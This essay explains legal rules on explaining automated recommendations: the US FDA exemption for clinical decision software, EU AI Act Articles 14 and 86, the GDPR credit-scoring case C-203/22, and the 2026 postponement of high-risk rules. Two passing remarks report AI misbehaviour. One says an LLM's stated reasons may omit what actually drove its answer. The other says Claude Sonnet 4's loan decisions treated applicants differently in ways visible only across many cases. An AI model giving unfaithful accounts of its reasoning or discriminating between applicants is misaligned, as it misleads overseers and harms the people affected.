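MYCIN's developers argued that doctors answer for their decisions and so must be able to see why a program recommends something. American law now contains a version of this argument, but it creates an incentive to explain advice rather than a requirement. European law also gives rights to people who never see the program but are affected by the decision, such as refused loan applicants. They need a different explanation from the one a doctor needs, because they want to know what counted against them rather than whether the advice suits a particular patient.

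### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

In 2016 Congress exempted some medical software from regulation as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how it interprets the exemption. Software must meet four conditions:

- It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
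- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

A company can still sell a program that doesn't explain its recommendations, but the program then counts as a device. The law therefore treats a clinician's review as a partial substitute for the regulator's. Some programs would count as devices however well they explained their recommendations. These include the AI in an earlier section that judged photographs of moles, because it analyses images, and any program that gives its recommendations to patients.

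The FDA's non-binding advice on meeting the review condition is that developers should state which patients the program is for and which facts it uses. They should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical tests, so that clinicians can judge whether these apply to their own patients. The program should flag anything unusual about the case, such as a missing test result.

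One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it fails the review condition because clinicians can't tell which facts it takes from the patient's record, how varied the test cases were, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a published guideline.

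The FDA considers no explanation good enough for an urgent decision, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. MYCIN would probably fail this test when advising on bacterial meningitis, which can kill within hours, even though doctors could ask for explanations by typing WHY and HOW as often as they liked.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the new version with the one from 2022:

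| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single recommendation instead of a list | Made the program a device | FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions |
| A score for the risk of a disease | Made the program a device | FDA will not enforce the rules in some cases, such as long-term heart risk, but will for risk in the next 24 hours |
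| Description of the method | Detailed | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |
| Over-reliance on automated advice | Discussed under the condition about recommendations | Discussed under the condition about independent review |

The FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules against programs that give a single recommendation, but it has not decided that they meet the conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency could change its mind.

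Some critics who thought the old requirements were virtually impossible to meet welcome the shorter descriptions. The change also fits the experiments in which long explanations distracted people from the case itself. But a summary of the method may not help a doctor see what went wrong with a particular patient.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, objects that the FDA cites only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. The complaint about the citation is fair, but newer experiments have found plenty of over-reliance, including among radiologists. These experiments give much less support to the exemption's assumption that professionals who can review the basis of advice will stop relying on it too heavily.

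### Warning the person in charge

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses over-reliance more directly. Article 14 requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them. These include systems that assess credit or choose job applicants, as well as many medical devices.

According to the text on activeMind.legal, the supplier must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limitations. It must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may over-rely on its output, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. Neither duty requires the supplier to give reasons for each recommendation. The duty to explain limitations looks more useful than the duty to raise awareness, because in the earlier experiments, telling people where an AI tends to fail worked better than a general warning.

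Suppliers also control only part of the problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act, by focusing on suppliers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If a bank gives its officers two minutes per application and makes them fill in a form for every override, they will probably follow the program whatever its supplier has told them.

### The ten-euro phone contract

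The leading European case on explaining decisions to the people they affect began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a mobile contract that cost €10 a month. The company relied on an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The customer asked how the agency had reached this result. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in February 2025 (case C-203/22).

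The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell customers how far different data would have led to a different result.

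For example, the loan classifier from the first section put the applicant's risk of default at 31%, and the bank refused anyone above 20%. With average repayments, her estimated risk would have been 17%. The bank could therefore tell her that lower repayments would have got her the loan, and she would know to check the repayments figure first.

The same method could hide the effect of her postcode, which she might want to challenge. An average postcode would have lowered her risk, but only to 28%, which is still too high. If the bank listed only the changes that would have reversed its decision, it would not mention her postcode. The Court's demand for the principles *actually applied* ought to prevent this, since it in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. But faithfulness is hard to guarantee with an LLM, whose stated reasons may leave out what influenced its answer.

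The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court answered that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from that right.

This right mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone, but it may also cover some advisory systems. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court decided that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank whose officers almost always follow the score may therefore owe an explanation even if a person signs the refusal.

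### Article 86 and decisions made with advice

Article 86 of the AI Act fits advisory systems better because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a system, even when a person makes the final choice. It lets people ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the full text on its page *Article 86*.

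The right applies only if the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit assessment and recruitment. A diagnostic program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device comes under Annex I, so Article 86 doesn't give its patients this right. The article also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which is one reason AlgoSoc expects, in a commentary, that it will remain secondary to the GDPR.

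### Which rules apply in December 2026?

Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems a few days before they were due. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. It therefore applies to Article 14, which is in Section 2, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* shows, but not to Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

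| Rule | Who gets the explanation or warning | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US exemption for clinical software | Health care professionals | Applies, with FDA guidance from January 2026 |
| GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case | People subject to automated decisions | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on Annex III systems | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026 |
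| AI Act, Article 14, for Annex III systems such as credit assessment | People overseeing the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for Annex I products such as medical devices | People overseeing the system | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Probably nobody can use Article 86 yet. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the EU has postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains most of the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

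A second difficulty may last longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reads the provision this way too. For credit assessment the date is 2 December 2027, and every program that a bank uses today was on the market before then. Read literally, no private bank owes its customers an explanation under Article 86 at the moment, and a bank that kept the same program unchanged might never owe one. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

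Arguably, this exception doesn't limit a customer's right to an explanation. The preamble to the Omnibus describes it as a grace period that lets companies keep selling an existing design without new certification, which has little to do with that right. The EU also left Article 86 out of the postponement, and it would be odd to bring a right into force that nobody could use. A court will probably have to decide. Until then, a refused borrower has a much safer claim under the GDPR.

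### Would these explanations reveal a mistake?

The American rule is the most likely to help someone catch wrong advice. A doctor who can see which facts a program used may notice that it ignored a recent heart attack, as in Swartout's digitalis example. A doctor who knows that the developers never tested the program on pregnant women can be careful with a pregnant patient. A professional can find such mistakes quickly, without redoing the diagnosis.

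But the condition concerns what the software is *intended* to enable. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that they meet it, but it doesn't ask them to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians reject. A program could satisfy every item in the guidance and still have the effect seen in several of the experiments, where explanations made people follow advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The FDA could address this by asking for a trial that includes cases the program gets wrong.

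Article 14 doesn't require an explanation of any particular recommendation. It could still help overseers catch errors if suppliers described their systems' weak points precisely enough for them to know which cases to check.

Refused applicants know their own circumstances better than the bank does, so they can spot a wrong figure at once without understanding the classifier. No loan officer could make this check as easily. But applicants can do it only if the explanation includes the figures. A letter that gave "affordability" as the main element of the decision might satisfy Article 86, but the applicant would have nothing to check.

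Applicants are unlikely to detect discrimination from the explanations they receive. As with Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, each reason may look sensible, and the difference in treatment shows up only when somebody compares many cases.

### Is the right worth having anyway?

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge a decision if they don't know the reasons for it. They may want to challenge more than mistakes. For example, someone applying to a bank may accept all its figures but object to one of its rules. People also need the reasons to plan what to do next, according to the moral case for a right to explanation.

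The right may also change what the bank does before anyone asks for an explanation. A bank that has to tell customers which principles it applied must first find out, and may then discover the postcode problem. It might also decide that a readable model is less trouble than an opaque one with a second program to explain it. Customers would then benefit even if few of them requested explanations, although they would presumably pay part of the cost of preparing them.

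Explanations can also be more informative when read together. A consumer group that collected 500 refusal letters from one bank might notice a pattern that no single applicant could see. This works only if the letters give the real reasons for refusal, so regulators need access to more than the letters. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can still obtain documentation about AI systems, now by asking the authority that supervises the market.

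The most serious worry is that an explanation could stop people from complaining when they should. A fluent, reasonable letter could well convince some applicants that a wrong refusal was right. The experiments on persuasive explanations mostly tested people deciding about somebody else, so they don't show how refused applicants would react. The GDPR offers some protection, because people subject to a fully automated decision can usually demand that a person review it. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation but not to a review.
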